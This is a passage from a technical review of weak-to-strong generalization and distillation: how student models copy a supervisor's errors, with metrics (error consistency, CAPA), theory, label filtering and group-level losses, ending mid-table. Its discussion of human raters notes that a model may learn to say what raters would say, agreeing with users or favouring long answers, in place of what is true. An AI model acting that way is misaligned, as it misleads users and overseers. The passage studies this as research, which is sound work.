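The reference-trained models had also trained on the supervisor's half of the data, while the students trained on the other half. The researchers could therefore test both comparison models on the student's training cases, but the students and the reference-trained models differed in their training examples as well as their labels. A cleaner experiment would train copies of the same model on the same examples, some with the supervisor's labels and some with reference labels, and repeat each version several times. Researchers could then compare how often each version gives the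 supervisor's wrong answer on any test case.

On tasks with more than two possible answers, the student's choice of wrong answer can help show whether it copied its supervisor. A chess position usually has many bad moves, so a student that picks the same one as its supervisor is more likely to have copied it than a student that picks another. But language models often choose the same wrong option without being trained on each other's answers, as Kim and colleagues found in their comparison of 71 models. The reference-trained model is again the right comparison, because if it usually makes the same bad move, the student may not have learned it from the supervisor.

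### Error consistency and CAPA

Researchers often summarize the overlap between two models' mistakes with a single number. One such measure is error consistency, which divides the overlap beyond chance by the maximum possible overlap beyond chance. It was 0.41 for Student A and 0.17 for Student B.

We can score the reference-trained model against the supervisor in the same way. The two are both right or both wrong on 81% of cases, compared with 77% expected by chance, so their error consistency is 0.04/0.23, or 0.17 again. A student can therefore have an error consistency of 0.17 without having copied anything, but difficulty alone doesn't explain Student A's 0.41.

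Small differences in error consistency mean little when the models' accuracies differ. Error consistency reaches 1 only if two models are right on exactly the same cases, which is impossible if one scores 80% and the other 91%. The highest possible value for that pair is 0.57, and for the supervisor and the reference-trained model it is 0.35. This is why Student B and the reference-trained model can both score 0.17 even though the supervisor also got wrong 44% of the cases Student B missed and 60% of those the reference-trained model missed.

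Goel and colleagues point out two other weaknesses of error consistency. It treats two different wrong answers as agreement, so two models that always give different wrong answers would seem very similar. It also ignores confidence. If one model gives "yes" a probability of 51% and another gives it 49%, they count as giving opposite answers, even though they barely differ.

Their alternative, *Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement* (CAPA), works with the probabilities that models give to each option. For a single question, the observed agreement is

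*p*₁(option 1) × *p*₂(option 1) + *p*₁(option 2) × *p*₂(option 2) + …,

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two models' probabilities. This is the chance that the models would choose the same option if each picked at random according to its own probabilities. CAPA averages it over all questions. If *a*₁ and *a*₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the right answer, and every question has *k* options, the agreement expected by chance is

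chance agreement = *a*₁*a*₂ + (1 − *a*₁)(1 − *a*₂)/(*k* − 1)

The division by *k* − 1 is there because two models that are both wrong can choose different wrong options. The rest of the calculation is the same as for error consistency:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A score of zero means the models agree as often as independent models with the same accuracies would, and a negative score means they agree less often. If we know only the models' final answers, we can give each chosen option a probability of 1. On a two-answer task, CAPA then equals error consistency, so it is also 0.41 for Student A and 0.17 for Student B.

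Calculating CAPA from probabilities creates a different problem, because a student could copy its supervisor perfectly and still get a low score if its probabilities are close to even. Suppose two identical models always give one option 51% and the other 49%. Their observed agreement is 0.51² + 0.49², or just over 0.5, and the chance agreement is also about 0.5, so their CAPA is close to zero. It would be safer to calculate CAPA from the final answers as well and see whether the two versions agree.

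CAPA and error consistency both average over the whole test and measure only how much mistakes overlap. Neither can distinguish copying from shared difficulty without the reference-trained model as a baseline. They also don't show whether the shared mistakes are spread across many kinds of case or all occur in one.

### Does similarity before training predict the gain?

Goel and colleagues also measured how similar each student was to its supervisor before it trained on the supervisor's labels. The more similar the two models were, the less the student later improved on its own starting accuracy, with a correlation of −0.85.

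Much of this correlation came from differences in accuracy. A student that starts out much less accurate than its supervisor is likely to make different mistakes and has more to learn. Controlling for the accuracy gap weakened the correlation to −0.35. This was still statistically significant, but similarity was associated with only about 12% of the remaining variation in gains.

The researchers propose that a supervisor can teach a student more if it has knowledge the student lacks. This explanation is plausible and fits the students' 42.2% accuracy on cases where only the supervisor was right. However, similarity depended mostly on the task and varied little between pairs of models on the same task. The 180 combinations of pair and task are therefore closer to 15 independent observations, so the evidence is weaker than the number of training runs suggests.

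The choice of models may also have affected the correlation. Goel and colleagues dropped three weaker supervisors from the analysis after finding that they made students less accurate on some tasks, so the correlation leaves out some of the cases where a supervisor did the most harm.

Similarity between student and supervisor would not be a test for copying even if it were reliably linked to the gain in accuracy. A student that starts out less accurate than its supervisor would improve even by copying it perfectly, errors included. A developer who chose a supervisor because it differed from the student might get a larger gain, but some of those differences would be supervisor mistakes that the student didn't make before and could now learn.

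## Which supervisor errors a student learns

Student A corrected 130 of its supervisor's 150 slips and none of the 50 systematic errors. Training tends to produce this result for a simple arithmetical reason.

A classifier usually trains by reducing *cross-entropy*, a penalty that grows as the model gives less probability to the label. If a student can't tell certain cases apart, it gives them all the same probability of "yes". The average penalty is lowest when that probability equals the share of "yes" labels among those cases.

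Suppose the invented supervisor labels 1,000 training X-rays that all show an enlarged heart, making its usual 150 slips and 50 systematic errors. The systematic errors fall on the 50 X-rays that also show a chest drain. Of the other 950, 800 are labelled "enlarged" and 150 "not enlarged", so the student learns to give "enlarged" a probability of about 84%. Because that is above half, it answers "enlarged" for all of them, even where the supervisor slipped. Every X-ray with a drain has the wrong label, so the student learns the wrong answer for those. On new X-rays with the same mix, it scores 95%, against the supervisor's 80%.

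Occasional wrong labels don't stop a student from learning the right answer, but it learns the supervisor's error once wrong labels are the majority in a group of cases it can recognise. It can even make the error more often than the supervisor did. If the supervisor had missed only 30 of the 50 enlarged hearts with a drain, the student would give "enlarged" a probability of 40% in those cases and answer "not enlarged" for all 50.

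A student that couldn't detect the drains would do better. It couldn't tell the 1,000 X-rays apart, and because 80% of them were labeled "enlarged", it would give that answer for all of them and be right every time.

Real models don't sort cases into such neat groups, and they need enough examples of a pattern to learn it. They can also memorise individual errors. But experiments with planted errors produce broadly similar results.

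### Equal accuracy, different errors

Burns and colleagues first tried a case where the student could reproduce its supervisor exactly. They ran a mid-sized model from the GPT-4 family on SciQ, a set of science questions, and recorded its internal features for each question. Each supervisor was a linear classifier that used only the first few of these features. Each student was also a linear classifier but used more of the features, so it could copy its supervisor by giving the extra ones no weight. The supervisors trained on 10,000 questions with reference labels and then labelled another 13,000 for the students.

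The students barely improved on their supervisors. They agreed with their supervisors much more often than the supervisors were correct, so they were repeating many of the supervisors' mistakes. Agreement still fell short of 100%, probably because the training data was finite and the training method slightly penalised large weights.

The researchers then replaced the supervisors' labels with reference labels, randomly flipping enough of them to match the supervisors' accuracy. Students trained on these became much more accurate than the labels. In a third version, the researchers randomly flipped some labels from a supervisor with 300 features. The student came close to the accuracy of that supervisor's original labels. Like Student A, it had copied the supervisor's own errors but not the random ones.

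The next experiment used the language datasets. For each one, Burns and colleagues made several sets of labels with the same error rate as a small model's. One was the small model's own labels. For the others, they started from reference labels and flipped:

- random cases
- the cases with the longest prompts
- the cases with the shortest prompts
- the cases on which the reference-trained strong model was least sure
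- the cases on which that model was most confidently right

The results varied widely, although every set of labels was equally accurate. The paper plots them for individual datasets without giving summary figures, but it concludes that students generalise better when errors are harder to imitate. Students overcome random flips most easily. Prompt length is a pattern a language model can easily pick up, and students learned the long-prompt errors much faster than a small model's natural errors.

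In the most extreme test, the researchers ended every question with the supervisor's opinion that the proposed answer was correct or incorrect, followed by "What do you think?" The student could match the labels just by repeating that opinion. The average performance gap recovered (PGR) fell from about 0.2 on the original prompts to 0.002 with plain training, and from about 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence term. Results with the confidence term varied a good deal across datasets, and several still showed a real gain.

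Chatbot training can resemble this test. Users often state their beliefs in the prompt, and raters tend to reward answers that agree with those beliefs. The student can then predict many of the raters' mistakes from the prompt alone.

### Overfitting to the supervisor

More training can make a student worse because the student learns the supervisor's systematic errors more thoroughly. Fresh data fixes ordinary overfitting, which comes from memorising particular examples, but it doesn't fix this problem if it comes from the same supervisor, because it contains the same errors.

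This would explain why accuracy on the chat-preference data often rose and then fell early in training. In the X-ray example, nearly every batch of training cases supports the general rule for recognising an enlarged heart, while only one case in 20 supports the exception for drains. The student will probably learn the general rule first, especially if pretraining has already taught it most of what it needs. For a while it will also apply the rule to X-rays with drains and get them right, until it learns the exception.

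The results for the different kinds of planted error fit this account. With a small model's natural errors, Burns and colleagues often saw the student improve at first and then learn the errors. Students began learning the long-prompt errors much sooner. With random flips, students often kept improving throughout. Accuracy also typically rose steadily when the student was only slightly larger than its supervisor.

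Stopping training at the best moment helps, but finding that moment requires reference labels. Standard ways of limiting overfitting did not help much. The team tried penalising large weights more strongly, randomly switching off parts of the network during training, and restricting the changes that training could make to each layer. They point out that their large students were already poor at copying, so such limits might matter more for a student that copies easily.

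A student that learns its supervisor's errors may still represent the right answers. On some of the language datasets, researchers trained a strong model on a weak model's labels, then used reference labels to fit a linear probe to its activations. The probe was 78% accurate, compared with 72% for a probe on the same model before that training and 82% for training the whole model on reference labels. Training on the faulty labels had made the right answers easier to read from the model's activations, and the probe clearly outperformed the student's own answers. Some of a student's copied errors may therefore arise late, when it turns what it represents into an answer. Fitting the probe still requires reference labels.

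### How the confidence term works

The confidence term reduces copying by mixing the student's own opinion into its training labels. For a yes-or-no question, the loss given earlier is equivalent to training the student on this target:

target = (1 − α) × supervisor's probability of "yes" + α × student's firm guess (1 for "yes", 0 for "no")

Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 90% and the student's firm guess is "no". With α at 0.75, the target for "yes" is 0.25 × 0.9, or 22.5%. Even a completely certain supervisor would raise it only to 25%. Once α is that high, the supervisor's label for that question can no longer switch the student's answer to "yes", though the answer can still change because of what the student learns from other questions.

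The term protects the student from a bad label when the student is right, but it also protects the student's mistake when the supervisor is right. It can also preserve an error that the student copied from the supervisor early in training.

For the largest students, α passes 0.5 about 13% of the way through training. Before then, a confident enough label outweighs the student's guess, so the student needs to learn the task in that period without learning many of the supervisor's errors.

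Some of the results fit this explanation. The term made smaller students, whose own guesses are less reliable, slightly worse, even with a lower maximum α of 0.5. It also hurt performance on some datasets where larger models score lower than smaller ones even with reference labels. Goel and colleagues trained their students with this term, and those students lost more than half of the right answers that only the supervisor had. Entrenchment could explain part of that loss, but testing this would require comparing them with the same students trained without the term.

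Burns and colleagues also tried rewarding the student for being confident in either answer. This generally worked less well, and it failed when one answer was much more common than the other.

### How similar cases correct a label

There are two lines of theory about when a student will reject a wrong label. The first is based on the idea that a good student treats similar cases alike.

Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, consider a crude supervisor for film reviews. It labels a review positive if "incredible" appears more often than "horrible", negative if "horrible" appears more often, and otherwise gives no label. A student that only counts words can match every label by giving weight to only those two words. It then copies every mistake and can only guess on reviews without a label. A student that works from sentence embeddings,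 which place texts with similar meanings close together, can't match the labels as easily, because a glowing review that the supervisor labels negative for mentioning a "horrible" villain will be close to other glowing reviews.

Their theory makes this precise. Call two reviews neighbours if one is a paraphrase of the other, and call a student stable on a review if it gives all the neighbours the same answer. *Expansion* measures how well neighbours connect the correctly labelled cases to the wrongly labelled ones. If it is 0.8, any large enough set of correctly labelled cases has neighbours among the wrongly labelled ones, and their share of the wrongly labelled cases is more than 0.8 times the set's share of the correctly labelled ones. The argument then runs:

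1. Training makes the student agree with most labels, so it gets most of the correctly labelled cases right.
2. Many wrongly labelled cases are neighbours of those cases.
3. A stable student gives neighbours the same answer, so it gets these right as well, despite their labels.

It follows that

correction rate > expansion × share of correctly labelled cases that the student gets right and is stable on

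If that share is 95% and expansion is 0.8, the student corrects more than 76% of the wrong labels. It could copy more of them only by making new mistakes on similar cases or treating neighbouring cases differently.

In practice, nobody knows in advance which right answers the student will keep. Lang and colleagues therefore prove a bound based on how often it disagrees with its labels. For a student that is stable everywhere and fits the labels reasonably well, the bound for each class is

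student error ≤ disagreement with labels + supervisor error × (1 − 1.5 × expansion)

If the supervisor is wrong on 20% of cases, the student disagrees with 20% of the labels, and expansion is 0.9, the student's error is at most 13%.

The same reasoning extends to cases without labels. It needs a stronger assumption, that these cases have enough neighbours among both the rightly and the wrongly labelled ones. Leaving aside very small sets, the bound for a stable student is

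error on unlabelled cases ≤ (disagreement − expansion × supervisor error) / (expansion × (1 − 2 × supervisor error))

With the same numbers, this gives about 4%. The numerator is roughly the disagreement that the supervisor's mistakes don't explain. A student that disagrees with its labels mainly where they are wrong will therefore also do well on examples for which it has no labels.

The researchers tested the film-review supervisor on IMDb reviews, with a linear student that took sentence embeddings as input. They used one language model to paraphrase reviews and GPT-4 to put the correct keyword into some of the paraphrases.

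| Labelled reviews | Expansion | Supervisor's error | Bound on student's error | Student's error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Negative | 0.85 | 11% | 5% | 4% |
| Positive | 0.50 | 33% | 37% | 35% |

The student corrected most of the mistakes on negative reviews but was slightly worse than its supervisor on positive ones. It disagreed with 12% of the labels on negative reviews and 29% on positive ones. The formula from the second section gives correction rates of about 86% and 41%. On positive reviews, the student also changed nearly a quarter of the right labels to wrong ones, which cancelled out its corrections. These rates are approximate because each of the student's figures is the worst of five training runs.

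The student misclassified 16% of the negative unlabeled reviews and 29% of the positive ones, which is much better than guessing.

Systematic errors tend to lower expansion. If a supervisor mislabels every X-ray with a chest drain, the nearest neighbours of a mislabelled X-ray are other X-rays with drains, which have the same wrong label. Few correctly labelled X-rays are close enough to correct the error. A developer can't easily check for this, because measuring expansion requires knowing which labels are wrong. Finding the set with the lowest expansion also takes too much computation, so Lang and colleagues approximated it by retraining the student on many samples of the data.

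### Errors the student cannot represent

The second line of theory looks at which errors a student is able to reproduce. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, study tasks where the answer is a number and measure error as the average squared difference. They call the remaining difference between a trained student's answers and its supervisor's labels the *misfit*, and they prove that

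student error ≤ supervisor error − misfit

The proof is geometric. It treats each possible way of answering all the questions as a point, and the squared distance between two points is the average squared difference between their answers. The student can reach only some of these points. Charikar and colleagues assume that the set of reachable points is *convex*, meaning that the student can also reach any mixture of two points it can reach. This holds when training adjusts only a model's last linear layer. They also assume that the student can reach the point that represents the true answers.

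Training moves the student to the reachable point closest to its supervisor. In the triangle formed by the supervisor, the student and the truth, the angle at the student must be at least 90 degrees, because otherwise the student could get closer to its supervisor by moving towards the truth. By Pythagoras, the squared distance from supervisor to truth is then at least the sum of the squares of the other two sides, which is the inequality above.

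A student that matches its supervisor's labels perfectly has a misfit of zero and gains nothing. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (2025) extends the result to classification, but with an unusual training method. The student's final layer is a weighted mixture of many simple classifiers, 100 in some experiments, and training minimises a particular measure of the distance between the student's probabilities and the supervisor's. With this method, the misfit predicted the gain well on language and image datasets.

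The result depends on the assumption that the student can reach the truth, though Charikar and colleagues show that it still holds approximately if the student can get close. If the student can't get close, the misfit may be a poor guide to the gain. In the earlier example with features *a*, *b* and *c*, the first supervisor answers 2*a* + *b* + *c* and its student answers 2*a* + *b*, so the misfit is 1 whatever the truth is. But the student's error is 1 higher than the supervisor's in one situation and 3 lower in the other.

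Li and Cai explain such cases by splitting the supervisor's error into a part that the student can represent and a part that it can't. For the simplest kind of linear student, which moves to the closest point it can reach, they prove that

student error = student's own floor + representable part of the supervisor's error

The student learns all of the representable part of the supervisor's error and none of the rest. Its gain over the supervisor is therefore the unrepresentable part minus the floor, which is the error the student would have if it trained on correct labels.

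This formula explains their two cases with a supervisor error of 5. In both, the floor is 2 and the supervisor's error consists of two independent parts, of sizes 4 and 1. If the student can't represent the larger part, its error is 2 + 1 = 3. If it can't represent the smaller part, its error is 2 + 4 = 6, which is worse than its supervisor's. The student's error therefore can't be predicted from the size of the supervisor's errors alone.

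In one simulation, the rank correlation between a supervisor's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.70 when the errors had no particular structure and 0.34 when the errors followed a pattern. Choosing the most accurate supervisor is therefore less reliable when supervisors' errors are patterned.

Many standard methods shrink a student's answers towards zero, and a wrong label can then make the student more accurate. In one of Li and Cai's examples, the student learns to give half the number its supervisor gives. If the truth is 1, the student answers 0.5 when the supervisor is correct and 1 when the supervisor wrongly answers 2.

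Neither line of theory closely describes a large language model. When training can adjust all of its weights, such a model can represent almost any pattern of errors in an ordinary dataset. In practice, short training helps protect it from copying the patterns that take longer to learn. Li and Cai's general formula covers training that stops early, but only for linear students.

### Learning which labels to trust

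Another approach is to remove bad labels before the student sees them. Burns and colleagues tried keeping only the 5% to 20% of labels the supervisor was most confident about. This helped when the labels were only about 60% accurate, but not once accuracy reached 70% to 80%. Confidence is also a poor guide to systematic errors, because a supervisor can be confidently wrong about a whole class of cases.

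*Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) instead trains a small network to predict whether a supervisor's answer is right from the supervisor's internal state at the end of the answer. The network learns from a dataset with reference labels, then scores the supervisor's answers on new data that has no labels. The student trains on the highest-scoring answers.

For general-knowledge questions, the network was trained on MMLU and applied to five other datasets. Of the labels it kept from a 0.6-billion-parameter supervisor, 98% were correct. A 14-billion-parameter student trained on these labels reached 87.1% accuracy, compared with 86.0% with randomly chosen labels and 87.0% with reference labels.

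The supervisor scored 52.6% on these datasets, so randomly chosen labels already gave a PGR of 0.97. The student scored 79.4% before any training, which is a PGR of 0.78. The researchers measure progress from the student's untrained score instead of the supervisor's, which makes the differences between methods easier to see. The filter helped more with a 13-billion-parameter student from another model family, raising its score from 74.7% to 80.9%, compared with 81.2% for reference labels.

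On chess puzzles, the 14-billion-parameter student did better with filtered labels (44.1%) than with reference labels (39.9%). The filter tended to choose easier puzzles, which helped smaller students but didn't explain the gain for larger ones. Some of the supposedly wrong labels it kept were good moves. A chess engine often rated them above the official answers, and replacing them with those answers made students slightly worse.

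These experiments don't show whether the filter removes systematic errors. The supervisors' mistakes occurred naturally, and Uzunoğlu and colleagues do not report separate results for the systematic ones. They leave noisy human labels to future work and warn that their method could amplify biases in the supervisor's internal representations. Anthropic's April study also doesn't show whether its label-selecting method removes systematic errors.

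If a systematic error appears in the dataset with reference labels, the network can learn to give it a low score even when the supervisor is confident. But if the error appears only in the new data, the network has had no examples of it to learn from and may well give it a high score. The network also worked less well when the form of the task changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess.

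Even if 98% of the kept labels are correct, the student will learn an error if the wrong 2% all concern one kind of case and make up most of the labels for it. The risk could grow when each student supervises the next. On chess, such a chain raised the largest student's score from 44.1% to 48.2%. But if a supervisor makes an error 60% of the time, its student can learn to make it every time, and the next student would then see only wrong labels for those cases unless the filter removed them.

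One could test this by planting errors on the longest prompts, as Burns and colleagues did, first in both datasets and then only in the new one. The correction rate on those prompts would show whether the filter had learned to recognise the error or only difficult questions.

### Are human errors easier to copy?

The small models in these experiments stand in for people. Burns and colleagues warn that a strong model may find human errors easier to copy than those of a small model. If raters are often wrong about some question, the rule "say what a person would say" fits their labels better than "say what is true", and the model may already be able to follow either rule. Earlier theoretical work calls a model that learns the first rule a *human simulator*.

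Almost all of the gain disappeared in the test that included the supervisor's answer in the prompt. A model that can predict its raters' verdicts almost perfectly is in nearly the same position as one that can read them in the prompt, so it could lose most of the gain too.

The best counterevidence is that larger students repeated their supervisors' mistakes less often than smaller students did, though part of that trend may come from questions that are hard for both student and supervisor. The supervisors were also small language models, whose mistakes the students had no particular reason to have learned about in pretraining.

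The theory of Lang and colleagues could support either side. If the student treats similar cases alike, it can't copy a human error without making mistakes on similar cases that people got right. But if it represents what people would think as clearly as it represents the truth, its representations of two cases with the same right answer can differ widely when people would be right about one and wrong about the other. It could then copy the errors without making extra mistakes.

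The raters prefer long answers and answers that agree with the user, and both features are easy to see in the text. These errors are closer to the long-prompt errors than to random flips, so the weak-to-strong results probably understate how much a student would copy them. There is less reason to think this about mistakes caused by tiredness or haste, which a model can't predict from the text.

Answering this question requires experiments with human labels. Burns and colleagues suggest testing whether the results are similar when third-grade children (about eight years old) supervise today's strongest models. The children's labels would contain human mistakes, and adults could supply the right answers on many school subjects.

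## Average gains with losses in known groups

Student A and Student B both score 91% on the invented test of 1,000 cases, so their averages can't separate them. If the developer knows which group each case belongs to, scoring the groups separately can. Lukasik, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2021), in *Teacher's pet*, set out four ways to combine the group scores:

- average error = sum over groups of (share of all cases × group's error rate)
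- balanced error = sum of the groups' error rates / number of groups
- worst-group error = the highest error rate of any group
- worst-*k* error = average of the *k* highest error rates

Suppose the test consists of chest X-rays from four parts of a hospital, and the supervisor's 50 systematic errors are on the 50 intensive-care X-rays that show a chest drain.

| | Cases | Supervisor | Student A | Student B |
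| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outpatients | 600 | 15% | 3% | 7% |
| General wards | 250 | 16% | 6% | 10% |
| Emergency | 100 | 20% | 7% | 13% |
| Intensive care, with drain | 50 | 100% | 100% | 20% |
| **Average error** | 1,000 | 20% | 9% | 9% |
| **Balanced error** | | 37.8% | 29% | 12.5% |
| **Worst-2 error** | | 60% | 53.5% | 16.5% |
| **Worst-group error** | | 100% | 100% | 20% |

Student A's balanced error is almost nine points lower than the supervisor's, and its worst-2 error is also lower, even though it has corrected nothing in the drain group. Both improvements come from the other groups. Only the worst-group error shows that the drain group has not improved. But that measure does not reflect progress in the other groups, and here it is based on just 50 cases, so chance affects it more.

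### Distillation and the hardest classes

In knowledge distillation, the student learns from the probabilities that another model gives to each possible answer. Developers mostly use it to make a small, cheap model from a large one. The dataset's own labels often count as well:

loss = (1 − α) × (distance from dataset's label) + α × (distance from supervisor's probabilities)

Lukasik and colleagues tested whether distillation helps every group equally. They treated each of ImageNet's 1,000 photo classes as a group and trained standard image networks with 18, 34 or 50 layers, setting α to 0.2. The table shows how distillation changed the student's accuracy, in percentage points.

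| Supervisor and student | Ten worst classes | All classes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 18 layers each | −3.80 | −0.13 |
| 34 layers and 18 layers | −3.60 | +0.15 |
| 34 layers each | −2.60 | +0.42 |
| 50 layers and 34 layers | −2.05 | +0.39 |
| 50 layers and 18 layers | −1.00 | −0.09 |
| 50 layers each | −0.43 | +0.39 |

The ten worst classes lost accuracy in all six supervisor-student pairings, even though average accuracy rose in four of those pairings. When both models had 34 layers, the loss extended to the 40 worst classes.

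These changes are relative to the same student trained only on the dataset's labels, which is the reference-trained model that the weak-to-strong experiments use as a ceiling. A student that gains 0.42 points has therefore exceeded that ceiling. The loss of 2.60 points means that the student did worse on its hardest classes than it would have done without a supervisor, not that it did worse than its supervisor.

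The ten worst classes after distillation may not be the same ten as before. But their average accuracy before distillation was at least as high as that of the original bottom ten, so they must have lost at least 2.60 points on average.

Distillation can also improve accuracy on the worst class. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in 10 classes, it raised average accuracy by 0.55 points and worst-class accuracy by 0.90. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the gains were 1.93 and 3.33 points. Lukasik and colleagues then removed training photos from both sets until the most common class had 100 times as many as the rarest. On the unbalanced CIFAR-100, average accuracy still rose from 43.2% to 45.4%, but accuracy on the ten worst classes fell from 2.3% to 0.9%. On the unbalanced CIFAR-10, even the worst class gained 4.4 points. Rarity alone therefore doesn't predict a loss, perhaps because a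 student can learn an easy class from few examples.

Wang, Narasimhan and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Distillation for Worst-class Performance*, found the same pattern on the ordinary versions of these datasets. Accuracy on the worst class rose on both CIFAR sets, but on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, it fell from 10.8% to 4.2% while the average rose by a percentage point. On the unbalanced CIFAR-10, however, their worst-class accuracy fell from 57% to 37%, and the average fell too. Both teams used 56-layer networks, so the details of training seem to matter a good deal.

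### How confident errors pass to the student

To find out why some classes suffer, Lukasik and colleagues examined the supervisor's probabilities on the unbalanced CIFAR-100. For each test photo they calculated a margin:

margin = probability of the right class − highest probability of any other class

If the supervisor gives the right class a probability of 20% and a wrong class 70%, the margin is −0.5. The researchers grouped the 100 classes into ten bands by the supervisor's accuracy. In five bands the average margin was negative, so the supervisor tended to give a wrong class a higher probability than the right one. In those bands, the student was generally less accurate than the supervisor.

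This is fairly good evidence that distillation amplified the supervisor's errors. Some classes will have landed in the lowest bands because the supervisor was unlucky with them, and a student should do slightly better than its supervisor on those, but this student did worse. Shared difficulty is also unlikely to explain the whole loss, because the same network did better on the ten worst classes when it trained on the dataset's labels. But the researchers don't report how often the student chose the same wrong class as its supervisor, which would be more direct evidence of copying.

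The student may have seen few wrong labels. As Lukasik and colleagues point out, a large enough supervisor will probably classify nearly all its training photos correctly, and the student trained on the same photos. The student's errors on new photos must then have come largely from the smaller probabilities in the supervisor's outputs, such as the probability it gave to a common class when the photo showed a rare one. Checking only whether the supervisor's top answers are right would miss this.

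Repeating the process made the worst classes still worse. In a separate run on the unbalanced CIFAR-100, the researchers used each student as the supervisor of the next:

| Training | All classes | Ten worst classes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dataset's labels | 44.2% | 3.0% |
| One round of distillation | 45.5% | 0.9% |
| Two rounds | 45.2% | 0.0% |
| Three rounds | 44.8% | 0.0% |

After two rounds, the student misclassified every test photo in its ten worst classes, yet its average accuracy was a point higher than without distillation.

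### Gains and losses among people

Lukasik and colleagues also tried distillation on UCI Adult, a dataset of about 48,000 people used to predict whether someone's income is at least $50,000. The supervisor was a *random forest*, which combines the answers of 500 decision trees, and the student was a single tree. Distillation raised the student's overall accuracy by 3.10 points, but the paper's main table shows losses of 5.94 points for Asian men and 2.38 points for Black women.

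The paper's appendix shows that these losses are for narrower groups. The 5.94-point loss applies only to low-income men in the Asian and Pacific Islander category, and high-income men in that category gained 19.6 points. If more than about 23% of the men in this category had high incomes, accuracy rose for these men as a whole. About 24% of everyone in the dataset had high incomes, so a rise is quite possible. The 2.38-point loss applies only to high-income Black women. Low-income Black women lost 0.14 points, so accuracy fell for Black women as a whole, but by much less than 2.38 points unless nearly all of them had high incomes.

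The 3.10-point gain is in balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracies for people with high and low incomes. Accuracy rose by 7.4 points for the high-income group and fell by 1.2 points for the low-income group. Ordinary accuracy, which weights the groups by size, would have risen by only about 0.9 points. The student had become more likely to predict a high income, which helped most high earners and harmed most groups of low-earning men.

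A gap between groups can also widen without any group doing worse on the measure being compared. In another experiment on UCI Adult, *Distilling Foundation Models for Agentic What-If Reasoning* (2026) measured the differences between racial groups in two rates: how often the model correctly predicts a high income, and how often it wrongly predicts one. A combined measure of these differences rose from 0.431 to 0.490 after distillation, even though the rate of correct high-income predictions rose in every racial group. The same measure for men and women fell slightly, from 0.093 to 0.080. A developer can't tell from the size of the gap whether a group is worse off than before, and therefore needs each group's scores.

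### When a background misleads the supervisor

Sometimes a model does badly on a group because it has learned a shortcut. In Waterbirds, a dataset for studying this, the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In 95% of the training photos, the bird appears on a matching background, so a model can do well on those photos by looking for water. The other 5%, such as ducks on grass, are the minority. The link between background and bird is a *spurious correlation*, one that holds in the data but doesn't determine the right answer.

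A student can learn such a shortcut even if its supervisor has not, so a large loss in one group doesn't prove that the student copied the supervisor. In *Debiased Distillation by Transplanting the Last Layer*, Lee and Lee (2023) started with a supervisor trained to avoid shortcuts on MultiNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another. The supervisor's worst-group accuracy was 78.8%, but after ordinary distillation on data that contained the spurious correlation, the student's was 46.2%. A student trained to avoid shortcuts without any supervisor did better. *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?* (2025) also finds that students are more biased than their supervisors.

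In weak-to-strong training, the shortcut can enter through two sets of data. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, distinguish the minority's share of the labelled data that trains the supervisor from its share of the unlabelled data that the supervisor then labels for the student. They derive each model's error for a task in which the answer is a number and training adjusts only a linear layer. If the two models represent backgrounds in unrelated ways and there is plenty of unlabelled data, the errors are proportional to

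supervisor's error: *p* + *S* × (test share − labelled share)²

student's error: 1 + *S* × (unlabelled share − labelled share)²

Each share is the minority's share of that set of data. *S* measures how far apart the two groups' backgrounds are, and *p*, which is at least 2, grows with the number of background features the supervisor uses. With *S* = 20, *p* = 2 and a test that is half minority cases, the formulas give:

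| Minority share of labelled data | Minority share of unlabelled data | Supervisor's error | Student's error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 5% | 6.05 | 1.00 |
| 5% | 50% | 6.05 | 5.05 |
| 40% | 40% | 2.20 | 1.00 |
| 40% | 10% | 2.20 | 2.80 |

The student does best when the two shares match, and in the last row it does worse than its supervisor. This happens because a supervisor trained on limited, noisy data makes errors in how it uses both the bird and the background. These errors tend to offset each other at the mix of backgrounds it trained on. At a different mix they no longer cancel, and the remaining error is consistent enough for the student to learn, so more unlabelled data with that same mix can't remove it.

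In the second row, balancing only the unlabelled data removes most of the student's gain. This is surprising because balancing a dataset is a standard remedy for spurious correlations. In this special case, the student's error is the same for both groups in every row, so the error can be equal across groups and still be much higher for both.

The theory leaves out an important kind of supervisor error, the permanent shortcut, because its supervisor would learn the right answers exactly if it had unlimited labelled data. The gain is also smaller, and the best share can differ, if the two models represent backgrounds in similar ways.

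Liu and colleagues therefore tested real image models on four datasets, using up to ten supervisor-student pairs. Their test had equal numbers of majority and minority cases, so their "average accuracy" gives both groups equal weight. When the supervisor had trained on the original, unbalanced data, balancing the unlabelled data reduced the gain in average accuracy in 32 of 40 comparisons and the gain in worst-group accuracy in 22 of 30. The supervisor and the test stayed the same, so a smaller gain means a less accurate student.

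When the supervisor had trained on balanced data, more minority cases in the unlabelled data usually helped. The gain in average accuracy was larger in 36 of 40 comparisons, and the gain in worst-group accuracy was larger in 29 of 30. If a supervisor mislabels many photos of ducks on grass, raising their share from 5% to 50% gives the student ten times as many examples to learn the mistake from. A better supervisor labels more of these photos correctly, which makes them useful training data.

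### Retraining on confident cases

Liu and colleagues propose a second round of training to recover the lost gains. The student first trains on the supervisor's labels as usual. It then trains again on the cases where it is most confident, with a penalty that is gentler on strong disagreement with the supervisor:

penalty = (1 − *p*^*q*) / *q*

Here *p* is the probability the student gives to the supervisor's label, and *q* is a setting between 0 and 1. If *p* is only 1%, the usual penalty, cross-entropy, is 4.6. With *q* at 0.7, the new penalty is about 1.4, so a wrong label has less effect on a confident right answer.

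The method improved average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons. The figures below are relative improvements over ordinary weak-to-strong training, so a 7% improvement on an accuracy of 60% would be a gain of 4.2 percentage points.

| Dataset | Misleading feature | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
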